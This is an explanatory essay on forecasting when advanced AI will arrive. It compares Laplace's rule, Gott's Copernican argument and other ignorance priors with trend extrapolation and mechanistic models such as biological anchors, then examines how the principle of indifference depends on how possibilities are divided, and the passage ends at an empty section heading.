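# When uninformative priors should yield to mechanistic models in AI timeline forecasting

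## Three ways to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone, such as doing nearly any mental work as well as a person. Forecasters build timelines in three main ways. Some start from near-total ignorance and reason only from how long researchers have tried without success. Others extend a measured trend, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A third group models the causes of progress (computing power, better algorithms, money, labour) and works out when they will suffice to reach the milestone. The resulting dates can differ by decades, and in some comparisons by most of a century.

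### How to read a timeline

A timeline spreads probability over possible arrival dates, and it may also reserve some for the possibility that the milestone never comes. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The more than fifty years between the last two dates form the long tail of his distribution. Someone who saw only the median would miss both this tail and the 10% chance of arrival within about two years.

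It often helps to break a timeline into yearly chances, each being the probability that the milestone arrives in that year if it has not arrived before. If the yearly chance is constant at *h*, the probability of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 5% a year, the probability is 51% within 14 years and 90% within 45.

In this example the median falls in year 14, but the most likely year is the first. Advanced AI can arrive in year 2 only if it didn't arrive in year 1, so the first year gets 5%, the second 4.75%, and each later year a little less. People easily confuse the median with the most likely year. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, placed its events in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then had a median of 2028, and Lifland, a co-author, had 2031. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines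 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized several newspapers for comparing the group's old most likely year with its new median, which made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was.

The yearly chance that advanced AI arrives can change over time. In a forecast based on past failure, it falls gradually because each year without success is a sign that the task is hard. In a mechanistic model, it can rise steeply as companies approach the amount of computing power assumed to be sufficient.

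### Prior, evidence and posterior

A prior is the probability distribution a forecaster holds before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. The forecaster calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a technology is either easy, with a 10% yearly chance of success, or hard, with a 1% yearly chance, and a forecaster gives each hypothesis 50%. Ten years pass without success. The probability of that outcome is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, if the technology is easy, and 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, if it is hard. The posterior probability of "easy" is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.90), or 28%, and the chance of success in the next year drops from 5.5% to 3.5%.

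A second forecaster who began with 90% on "easy" would still hold 78% after the same ten years, and would put the next year's chance at 8%. Both forecasters reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but ten failures are too few to bring their estimates together, so their forecasts still depend heavily on their priors. Forecasts of advanced AI depend on priors in a similar way if the only evidence they use is that nobody has built it yet.

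### What each method uses and leaves out

An ignorance prior, also called an uninformative prior, is a starting distribution meant to express no knowledge of the subject. To apply one to AI, a forecaster needs a date when serious research began (usually 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field) and the fact that the research has not yet succeeded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a slightly richer version with a thought experiment. Someone isolated since 1956 receives only an annual note of how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether it has reached its goal. In 2021, that person must estimate when it will. Davidson's answer also draws on how long comparable technological projects took, which makes it a semi-informative prior.

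The person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. The annual note reads "not yet" whether AI programs play poor chess or write working software. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence, along with any estimate of how far the field has come or which steps remain. The report provides a prior for others to update.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, without modelling its causes, until it reaches a threshold that stands for the milestone. The AI Futures Project gives a deliberately crude example. Leading AI companies were earning something like $20 billion a year in late 2025, and that revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Forecasters more often extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete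 with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons, largely on software tasks.

Because the method ignores causes, it can't predict changes in the trend, which could occur if growth in chip production or investment slows, or if AI begins to speed up AI research. The threshold is also a weak point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

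A mechanistic model forecasts the arrival date from the factors that would cause it. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarized its central question as how much it would cost to train a brain-sized AI model to do the most difficult work people do, and when somebody will be able to afford it. The report's inputs are an estimate of the computation required and projections of hardware prices, algorithms and budgets. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) compared the approach to a climate model, and trend extrapolation to drawing a line through past temperatures.

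The comparison with climate models makes the AI models look somewhat better than they are. Karnofsky pointed out that large numbers of experts have worked on climate modelling for decades, while Cotra's method had almost no history. A mechanistic model also omits any cause its builder did not list. Karnofsky named possible errors in both directions. Researchers might find no practical way to give an AI enough attempts at a task like original science, however much computing power they can buy, or somebody might discover a far cheaper route that the model omits. Many of the inputs are also guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that only some of the parameter values in its own model are based on data.

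### Milestones

Forecasts aim at different targets, and part of their disagreement comes from that alone.

Davidson's report forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines by its effects on the world, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

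More recent forecasts often use narrower milestones inside AI companies. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good at research as a whole that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. An automated coder need not meet this standard, since it might write flawless code for badly chosen experiments. The update also forecasts AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone that is close to AGI and in some respects more demanding.

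The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The gap was smaller on the forecasting platform Metaculus in late July 2026, where users' median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

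### How far apart the forecasts are

The table orders the forecasts by how much knowledge of AI they use, from least to most. Laplace's rule, in the first row, is an old formula for estimating the chance of success from a record of past trials.

| Forecast | Published | What it draws on | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, as Davidson applied it | March 2021, counting failures up to 2020 | Years of research without success | AGI | 20% by 2036 |
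| Davidson's semi-informative prior | March 2021 | The same failures, research inputs and comparable projects | AGI | 8% by 2036 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Computing power required and affordable | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Recent trends, and a model in which AI speeds up AI research | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

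These numbers are all less certain than they look in a table. Davidson's 8% is a central estimate, and other inputs Davidson found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. Cotra described the estimates in the 2020 draft as "very much in flux". The research group Epoch AI gave the median as 2052 in a January 2023 review, while other summaries of the same forecast round it to 2050 or 2055.

Epoch AI's review also gives figures for the second and third rows at the same dates. Davidson's semi-informative prior gave an 11% chance of advanced AI by 2050, and biological anchors gave 47%. By 2100 the figures were 20% and 78%, so the median under Davidson's method fell after 2100. The reviewers warned that the forecasts used different definitions of the milestone. They attributed most of the difference to the heavy tails of the less informed models, which assign substantial probability to futures in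 which AI still needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

Different milestones can explain only some of the gap between the forecasts at the top and bottom of the table. A superhuman AI researcher could well arrive before AGI, but Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Davidson gave only an 8% chance of a broadly similar milestone, with nine more years to reach it.

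Updating the earlier forecasts does not close the gap. If AGI has still not been built at the end of 2026, Laplace's rule will give about a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 20%, because fewer years remain and the years from 2021 to 2026 count only as six more failures. Over the same six years, forecasters who looked at AI itself moved their estimates earlier. Cotra had moved to a median of 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and put the range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

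In principle, the three approaches need not compete. Davidson offered a prior, which evidence about chips, algorithms and the abilities of existing systems should update. Someone who fully trusted a mechanistic model could adopt its date, but it is hard to know how much to trust such a model. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with getting most of the hard assumptions right but still finds the headline date about twenty years too late, chiefly because one input, the speed of algorithmic progress, was much too low. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back out to 2035 in January 2026. The group then shifted sharply towards 2027 in November.

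A forecast based only on a count of failed years could never have swung like that. It is steady because it uses so little information, and the value of that steadiness depends on how reliable the ignored information is. When should the lower rows of the table replace the upper ones, and how completely?

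## Forecasting from past failure alone with Laplace's rule

The 20% chance of AGI by 2036 in the first row of the table comes from Laplace's rule of succession. Thomas Bayes proved the theorem behind it in an essay that reached the Royal Society in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace made the rule famous by using it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Its reputation has been mixed, and John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed it, according to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989).

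### The sunrise problem

Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days and wants to estimate how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Three sunrises would hardly justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the observed days.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance *p* of rising every day, whatever happened on other days, and that nobody knows what *p* is. To express this ignorance he used a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every value of *p* between 0 and 1. The probability of *N* sunrises in a row is *p*ᴺ, so after seeing them the observer should weight each value of *p* by *p*ᴺ. The chance of another sunrise is the average of *p* under these new weights:

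∫ *p*ᴺ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ᴺ d*p* = [1/(*N* + 2)] ÷ [1/(*N* + 1)] = (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After three sunrises the answer is 4/5.

Bayes's own set-up gives the same result without calculus, as Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains. Someone rolls a ball along a table, marks where it stops, then rolls *N* more balls, all of which stop to the left of the mark. The *N* + 1 balls leave *N* + 2 gaps where the next ball could stop, counting the two ends. Each gap is equally likely because every ordering of the balls is equally likely. Only one gap lies to the right of the mark, so the chance that the next ball breaks the pattern is 1/(*N* + 2).

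In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), Laplace assumed that recorded history went back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. He added that the number is "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it.

This caveat matters even more over long periods. Under the rule, the chance that the sun rises on every one of the next *n* days is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1), which drops to one half when *n* reaches *N* + 1. An observer with only the historical record should therefore give even odds that the sun will fail to rise at least once in the next five thousand years. No astronomer of Laplace's time would have accepted that. They had good reason to trust their mechanics over the count, because it explained why the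 sun appears to rise and had predicted eclipses and the return of Halley's comet.

Laplace thus saw that knowledge of a cause should override the count of past cases, at least when the cause is understood as well as that of the sunrise. He gave no guidance for someone whose understanding of the cause is partial or untested, as is true of anyone with a mechanistic model of AI progress.

### Seventy years without AGI

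To apply the rule to AGI, Davidson treated each calendar year of research as a trial, an attempt that might have succeeded. Research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials, all failures. The chance of success in the next year was therefore 1/66.

We can read this fraction as the share of attempts that succeeded, after adding two imaginary attempts before 1956, one successful and one not. No real attempt at AGI has succeeded, so the only success in the calculation is the imaginary one.

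The chance of failure over a longer period is the product of the yearly chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel: 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI in the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%. The table repeats the calculation for the end of 2026, assuming AGI has still not arrived.

| | End of 2020 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed years | 64 | 70 |
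| Chance of AGI in the next year | 1/66, or 1.5% | 1/72, or 1.4% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | 1 − 65/81, or 20% | 1 − 71/81, or 12% |
| Median date | 2085 | 2097 |

The median date moves twelve years later over six years. Under the rule, the median wait after *N* failed years is another *N* + 1 years, so each further failed year postpones the median date by two years. The tail is also very long, so on the 2020 figures the probability of AGI does not reach 90% until 2605.

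AI systems improved greatly between 2020 and 2026, yet the yearly chance under Laplace's rule fell from 1/66 to 1/72. The drop is small because six more failures after the first 64 are weak evidence, but it would have been the same if AI research had stood still.

### What the rule implies about 1956

Davidson's main objection is that the rule makes early success too likely. Before any trials, *N* is zero and the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/11, so someone applying the rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within a decade at 91%. Yet people already knew then that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

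The optimism of the field's founders offers some defence of a high starting probability, but hoping for rapid progress is different from giving even odds that one year's work will produce a machine able to do virtually any mental task. Even if some founders did believe the odds were that high, they had little basis for it in the history of technology.

The early optimism also affects forecasts made much later. Under a uniform prior, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the run of failures so far. The general difficulty of such projects is another reason for doubt, and Davidson argues that leaving it out in 1956 makes the forecast for 2036 too high. The semi-informative prior corrects this by giving the first trial a much lower chance of success.

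The rule also does a poor job of predicting the record that forecasters apply it to. In 1956 it would have given 64 consecutive failures only a 1 in 65 chance. Suppose a forecaster had started with 20% on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The failures were certain under the first hypothesis but unlikely under the rule, because the rule was so optimistic at the start. By the end of 2020 the forecaster would therefore be 94% sure that AGI is impossible and would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at only about 1%.

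So the rule omits evidence for both lower and higher forecasts. Most ambitious research progresses slowly, which is a reason to forecast less than 20%, while by 2026 the progress of AI was a reason to forecast more than 12%. A forecaster who corrects only one of these omissions may produce a less accurate forecast than the original rule does.

### A version without a unit of time

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on whether the forecaster counts time in months, years or decades. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) looked for a formula without this defect.

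Their first method is to make the unit smaller and smaller. Suppose *T* years have passed without a success, and divide them into *N* equal periods. The next *t* years then contain *Nt*/*T* periods of the same length. By the earlier formula, the chance that all of them fail is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1 + *Nt*/*T*). As *N* grows without limit, this approaches

1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

The chance of continued failure now depends only on the ratio of the future period to the past one. With 64 years of failure and 16 to go, the ratio is 1/4, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is exactly 20%. At the end of 2026 the ratio is 1/7, which gives 12.5%. Laplace's rule gives almost the same figures, because after this many years of failure it makes little difference whether we count in years or shorter units.

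Their second method starts from the average number of successes per year, λ. A forecaster who knows nothing about λ should use the same prior whether time is measured in days or centuries, and the only prior with that property is proportional to 1/λ. After *S* successes in *T* years, this prior gives a probability of (1 + *t*/*T*)⁻ˢ that none will occur in the next *t* years.

For an event that has never happened, *S* is zero and the formula gives 1, which would mean the event is certain never to happen. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd. It happens because the prior puts unlimited weight on extremely small rates, and a record without successes does not rule them out. They recommend adding one imaginary success, which restores 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), but acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely. Their rule is therefore a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait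 and the record is still short.

The formula therefore removes the arbitrary unit of time but keeps the optimistic forecast for 1956. One year into the research, it still gives a 91% chance of success within the next ten years. The second derivation also shows that indifference about the unit of time cannot produce a forecast for AGI without the added assumption that success is not too rare.

### Gott's argument from an ordinary moment

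The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different route. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to come at any point in the wall's lifetime. There was a 50% chance that the visit came in the middle half of that lifetime, in which case the wall would stand for between a third of its current age and three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, and in 1993 Gott published the method in *Nature*. He called its premise the Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe.

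Let *r* be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has passed, and assume that *r* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The future will be at least *Y* times as long as the past whenever *r* is at most 1/(1 + *Y*), which has probability 1/(1 + *Y*). If the past is *T* years and the future is *t* years, then *Y* = *t*/*T*, which gives Sevilla and Erdil's formula. For AI, the lifetime is the period of research without AGI.

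The main objection to Gott's reasoning comes from the physicist Carlton Caves, who argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that it holds only for someone who does not know how old the thing is. A visitor who knows only that the wall is standing can reasonably assume that the visit is equally likely to fall at any point in the wall's lifetime. Once the visitor learns the wall's age, the randomness of the visit no longer matters. The visitor should then take whatever probabilities seemed reasonable for the wall's total lifetime, remove the lifetimes shorter than its present age, and rescale the rest.

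Caves gave examples in which the two procedures disagree. By Gott's formula, a woman on her fiftieth birthday has an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that a thirty-minute timer has been running for twenty minutes would, using the same formula, calculate a one in three chance that it will go off in less than ten more minutes, although it will go off in exactly ten.

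Gott's rule follows from a particular prior, in which the probability of a total lifetime *D* is proportional to 1/*D*². That prior suits someone who cannot identify any relevant time scale, such as a human lifespan or the length of a timer. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves called Gott's rule the best bet in that situation, but added that most phenomena, and human institutions in particular, have time scales that are easy to identify.

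In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's formula, each dog had an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered two-to-one odds, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 on average. *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), a Physics World article on the dispute, quotes Gott's reply: "I don't do bets." He said that the choice of old dogs was biased and that his theory would work for a dog picked at random from the 24. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

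Gott is right about random dogs, but he thereby concedes Caves's point. About half the dogs in a random sample will be in the first half of their lives. That does not give a particular twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24.

Philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defended a more modest version of Gott's argument in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). Monton had earlier called the argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush 2001). He and Kierland replied that Gott meant his formula only for cases where nobody has evidence about how long such things last. They imagined a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been shooting for a few minutes and another that has been shooting for years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the second one stop, so its greater age seems to be a reason to expect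 it to continue longer.

Monton and Kierland also disputed a step in Caves's mathematics. Long-lived things are more likely to be in progress at any given moment, and when Caves corrects for this, the correction cancels the effect of Gott's random timing. They answered that a forecaster's prior may already describe the things that exist now, in which case no correction is needed.

The reply justifies the formula for a visitor who knows nothing about how long a thing will last, but it does little to justify Gott's own use of it, since he applied it to his life expectancy at age 46. Monton and Kierland also agree with Caves on the point that matters most for AI, which is that people usually have evidence about longevity and should use it in place of the scale-free prior. For both, the effect of a thing's age then depends on the prior, and in some cases a greater age shortens the expected future.

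### Counting observers instead of years

Gott's argument assumes that a forecaster is equally likely to be living in any year of the research. One could instead assume that a forecaster is equally likely to be any of the people who will ever be interested in when AI arrives. If their number is growing quickly, most of them will live near the end of the research, so the expected arrival date is earlier.

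The post *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* (2015) compared the two approaches. Counting years since 1950 gave a 50% chance of AI by 2080. The post then used the growth of AI publications as a measure of interest and assumed a doubling time of five years, the short end of its range of five to ten. At that rate, the next five years would contain as much research as all previous years combined, which gave a 50% chance of AI by 2020 and 95% before 2035.

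If the cumulative total doubles every *d* years, the chance of no success in the next *t* years is 2 to the power −*t*/*d*. With a doubling time of five years, the yearly chance of success stays at 13% however many years pass without success, because the number of observers grows enough to offset the accumulating failures. The same formula gave a 22% chance that AGI would still not have arrived by the end of 2026, so AGI's absence is only mild evidence against the method.

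The weaker point is the choice of whom to count. The post noted that its writer was not an AI researcher and that when someone asks the question is not random. A reader raised another problem, which also affects the version that counts years. The argument predicts the end of a period of growing research, which could come without AGI if the money runs out, a catastrophe intervenes or people lose interest.

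### Where these rules work

Rules of this kind work best when events repeat, the record is long, and no known cause would improve the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil tested their formula on earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Given only the three earthquakes since 2010, it gave a 62% chance of another before 2030, while Laplace's rule applied to months gave 76%. Given the fourteen since 1906, the formula gave 56% and Laplace's rule applied to years gave 61%. As the record grows, the choice of uninformative prior matters less because the data increasingly outweigh it.

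AGI has never happened, so there are no real successes to outweigh the imaginary one that Laplace's rule adds. Forecasters also know of several relevant time scales, such as how quickly companies can build data centres and how long recent growth in spending could continue.

Even a crude account of causes can change a forecast a great deal. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series, baseball's championship, since 1908. Caves pointed out that Gott's formula gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the thirty major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, that probability would be 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. Gott's formula had given about an 8% chance of a title by then, and the equal-chance calculation 26%. We can't tell from one championship which method is better calibrated, but the equal-chance calculation added only the fact that thirty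 clubs compete for one title each year.

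## Why equal ignorance gives different probabilities

Giving thirty baseball clubs the same chance of a title applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no evidence favoring one over another. If exactly one of *n* such possibilities is true, each has a probability of 1/*n*. Laplace based his definition of probability on this idea, and his rule of succession also relies on it by assuming a uniform prior. Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921.

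The principle of indifference can seem too obvious to need an argument. Huemer (2009) writes in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* that anyone with more reason to believe one possibility than another has a reason to prefer it. Someone with no reason to prefer either must therefore have equal reason to believe both.

The principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on how people divide the same possibilities, a problem called partition dependence.

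### A book of unknown colour

Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's example of a book that nobody in the room has seen. They have no more reason to think its cover is red than to think it is not red, so the principle of indifference gives "red" a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" each get 1/2. The three add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1.

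We could instead list ten colours and give each 1/10. The probability of red then depends on how the list divides the colours. If we replace "red" with "scarlet" and "crimson", the list has eleven entries and the chance of some kind of red rises to 2/11, though nobody has learned anything about the book.

Keynes replied that "red" and "not red" should not be treated as equal alternatives, because "not red" divides into many other colours while "red" does not. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a paper defending the principle, applies his reply to a card drawn from an ordinary deck. "Not a spade" covers three suits and "spade" only one, so the chance of a spade is 1/4. The reply works well for cards because a deck has a definite list of suits, each with thirteen cards, but there is no such list for colours.

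### Cubes and chords

Van Fraassen gives a cleaner example in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the chance that the next cube has sides of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity treated with indifference | All cubes | Cubes with sides up to 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | Up to 2 cm | Up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
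| Area of a face | Up to 4 cm² | Up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | Up to 8 cm³ | Up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes. A cube has sides of at most 1 cm exactly when its volume is at most 1 cm³, so the two descriptions should have the same probability. But a uniform distribution over length gives a different probability than a uniform distribution over volume, because equal steps in length are unequal steps in volume.

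The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published puzzles of this kind a century earlier. In the best known, somebody draws a chord of a circle at random, and we want the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if every distance from the centre is equally likely, 1/3 if the chord's ends are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

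Many later writers agreed with him, but van Fraassen thinks their answer abandons the principle, which was supposed to supply probabilities when a problem leaves them out. If we must first learn which quantity has a uniform distribution, we have little use for the principle.

### Quiet years and quiet decades

Sevilla and Erdil constructed a similar conflict using units of time. Two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, have recorded no earthquakes in their region for ten years and want to estimate the chance that the next ten will also be quiet. Both use Laplace's rule. Ada counts one quiet decade, so she puts the chance of another at 2/3. Byron counts ten quiet years and multiplies the chances of quiet in each of the next ten, which gives 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%.

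Ada and Byron disagree because they began with different priors. Before looking at any records, Ada gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2. Byron gave it only 1/11, the same chance Laplace's rule gave in 1956 to a decade without AGI. Neither based their number on knowledge of earthquakes.

For AGI, counting in years or decades now gives similar probabilities because the record of failure is long. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, treating the seventy failed years as seven failed decades gives an 11% chance of AGI in the following ten years, and treating them as single years gives 12%. In 1966, after only ten years of failure, the two methods would have given 33% and 48%. Other units, such as the amount of research done, can produce larger differences.

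The choice of quantity can matter as much as the choice of unit. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a fixed amount of research remains before AGI, and that at a steady speed it will take between 10 and 40 years. The range from 10 to 20 years is one third of the possible durations, so indifference over durations gives a 1/3 chance that AGI arrives within 20 years. The slowest possible speed is a quarter of the fastest, and finishing within 20 years requires at least half the fastest speed. Two thirds of the possible speeds meet that requirement, so indifference over speeds gives a 2/3 chance.

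### Using the finest partition

An obvious fix is to divide the possibilities as finely as we can and assign equal probabilities only to the finest cases. This gives the right answer when we toss two fair coins. "No heads", "one head" and "two heads" look like three equal cases, but "one head" covers two outcomes, because either coin could be the one that lands heads. The finest division therefore has four outcomes, each with probability 1/4.

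Continuous quantities have no finest division. Dividing the spectrum into equal bands of wavelength, however narrow, doesn't settle the probabilities for the colour of the book, because bands that are equal in wavelength are unequal in frequency. Norton points out that light can be described equally well on either scale. The wavelength bands from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide, but in frequency the first is 150 terahertz wide and the second only 70.

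The choice of time unit raises the same difficulty. As the units shrink, Byron's forecast approaches 1/2, but the prior behind it becomes absurd. Counting in months gives a decade without the event a prior probability of only 1/121, and that probability approaches zero as the units shrink further.

Even where a finest partition exists, treating its possibilities as equally likely can make learning impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that we have seen 100 ravens out of 1,000, all of them black. If ravens can be only black or white and every combination of colours is equally likely, the probability that the other 900 are all black is less than one in 10²⁷⁰, because the colours of the first 100 are no evidence about the rest. Likewise, if every sequence of successful and failed years of AI research were equally likely, the chance of success next year would be 1/2 even after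 seventy failures.

Laplace's rule avoids this by giving equal probability to each possible number of successes instead of each possible sequence. With two draws from an urn of black and white balls, "two black", "one black" and "none black" get 1/3 each. After one black ball, the chance that the next is also black is then 2/3, compared with 1/2 if all four sequences are equally likely. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred this coarser partition because it allows learning from experience. That is a good reason to want such a prior, but the reason doesn't come from ignorance alone, and Carnap proved that infinitely many other priors also allow learning.

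*On the Principle of Indifference* tries to defend the finest partition by extending it to the contents of the urn. An urn with two balls could hold two black balls, one of each colour, or two white. Suppose we give each possibility a probability of 1/3, and then somebody draws a black ball and puts it back. The chance that the next draw is black rises from 1/2 to 5/6, so we have learned from the draw without giving up the principle.

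This is an improvement because it separates the urn's contents from the draw. But someone could treat each ball's colour as a separate unknown. There are then four equally likely ways to colour the two balls, the mixed urn has a probability of 1/2, and the answer is 3/4. The paper counts the mixed urn only once because the order of the balls does not matter. Whether that is right depends on how somebody filled the urn. If they tossed a coin to choose each ball's colour, a mixed urn would be twice as likely as an all-black one.

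### Jaynes and the symmetry of the problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes offered a more sophisticated repair in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). He argued that we should be indifferent between problems instead of between events. If two people face problems that are the same in every respect they know about, they should assign the same probabilities. Anything the problem leaves unspecified should therefore make no difference to the answer.

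Bertrand's puzzle does not specify the size or position of the circle. Jaynes imagined somebody tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. If the circle's size makes no difference, the chance that a chord's midpoint lies within a distance *r* of the centre must have the form (*r*/*R*)^*q*, where *R* is the radius and *q* is positive. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre, so the chance of a long chord is (1/2)^*q*. Bertrand obtained 1/3 by choosing random endpoints, but that method is ruled out because it does not produce a distribution of this form. If moving the circle slightly also makes no difference, *q* must equal 1, and the chance is 1/2.

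Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes also cited a much more important success from the nineteenth century, when James Clerk Maxwell predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density by judging which arrangements of molecules were equally possible. Experiments confirmed Maxwell's prediction, even though it seemed to contradict common sense.

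These successes are good evidence that indifference can lead to knowledge about the world, but weaker evidence that it can do so from ignorance alone. Jaynes acknowledged that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords by tossing straws. His prediction holds for people because of a fact about how they throw, namely that they lack the skill to aim at one part of a small circle.

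The same approach works for some quantities that must be positive, such as lengths and durations. If the unit of measurement makes no difference, the probability of a range should depend only on the ratio between its ends. The range from 1 to 2 then has the same probability as the range from 10 to 20. This is called a log-uniform distribution, and it removes the conflict between lengths and areas if the factory's cubes have a minimum size. For sides between 1 and 3 cm, the chance of a side under 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 63%, and the calculation by area gives the same figure. The log-uniform distribution gives no answer for the original factory, whose cubes can be arbitrarily small, because the range down to zero has infinite weight. Sevilla and Erdil's prior for an unknown rate had the same problem when there were no past successes.

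Log-uniform distributions also give the same probability whether we apply them to the duration or the speed of research. The ranges from 10 to 20 years and from 20 to 40 years both span a factor of two, so they are equally likely, and the chance of AGI within 20 years is 1/2.

But this agreement holds only under multiplication and division. Van Fraassen reports an objection by the philosopher Peter Milne that uses a 10 cc glass of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform distribution over the share of water gives a 27% chance that at least half the glass is water. The same distribution over the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Converting the share into the ratio takes subtraction as well as division, and no log-uniform distribution stays log-uniform under both.

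At the end of 2026, a forecaster can estimate either how much longer AGI will take or how long the whole effort will have taken since 1956, which is always 70 years more. If AGI is between 10 and 40 years away, the total will be between 80 and 110 years. A log-uniform distribution over the remaining time gives a 50% chance of AGI within the next 20 years, but a log-uniform distribution over the total gives 37%. The forecast therefore depends on the starting date, though not on the unit of time.

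Jaynes admitted he could not solve the wine and water problem. He suspected it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy every symmetry at once.

### Shackel's two strategies

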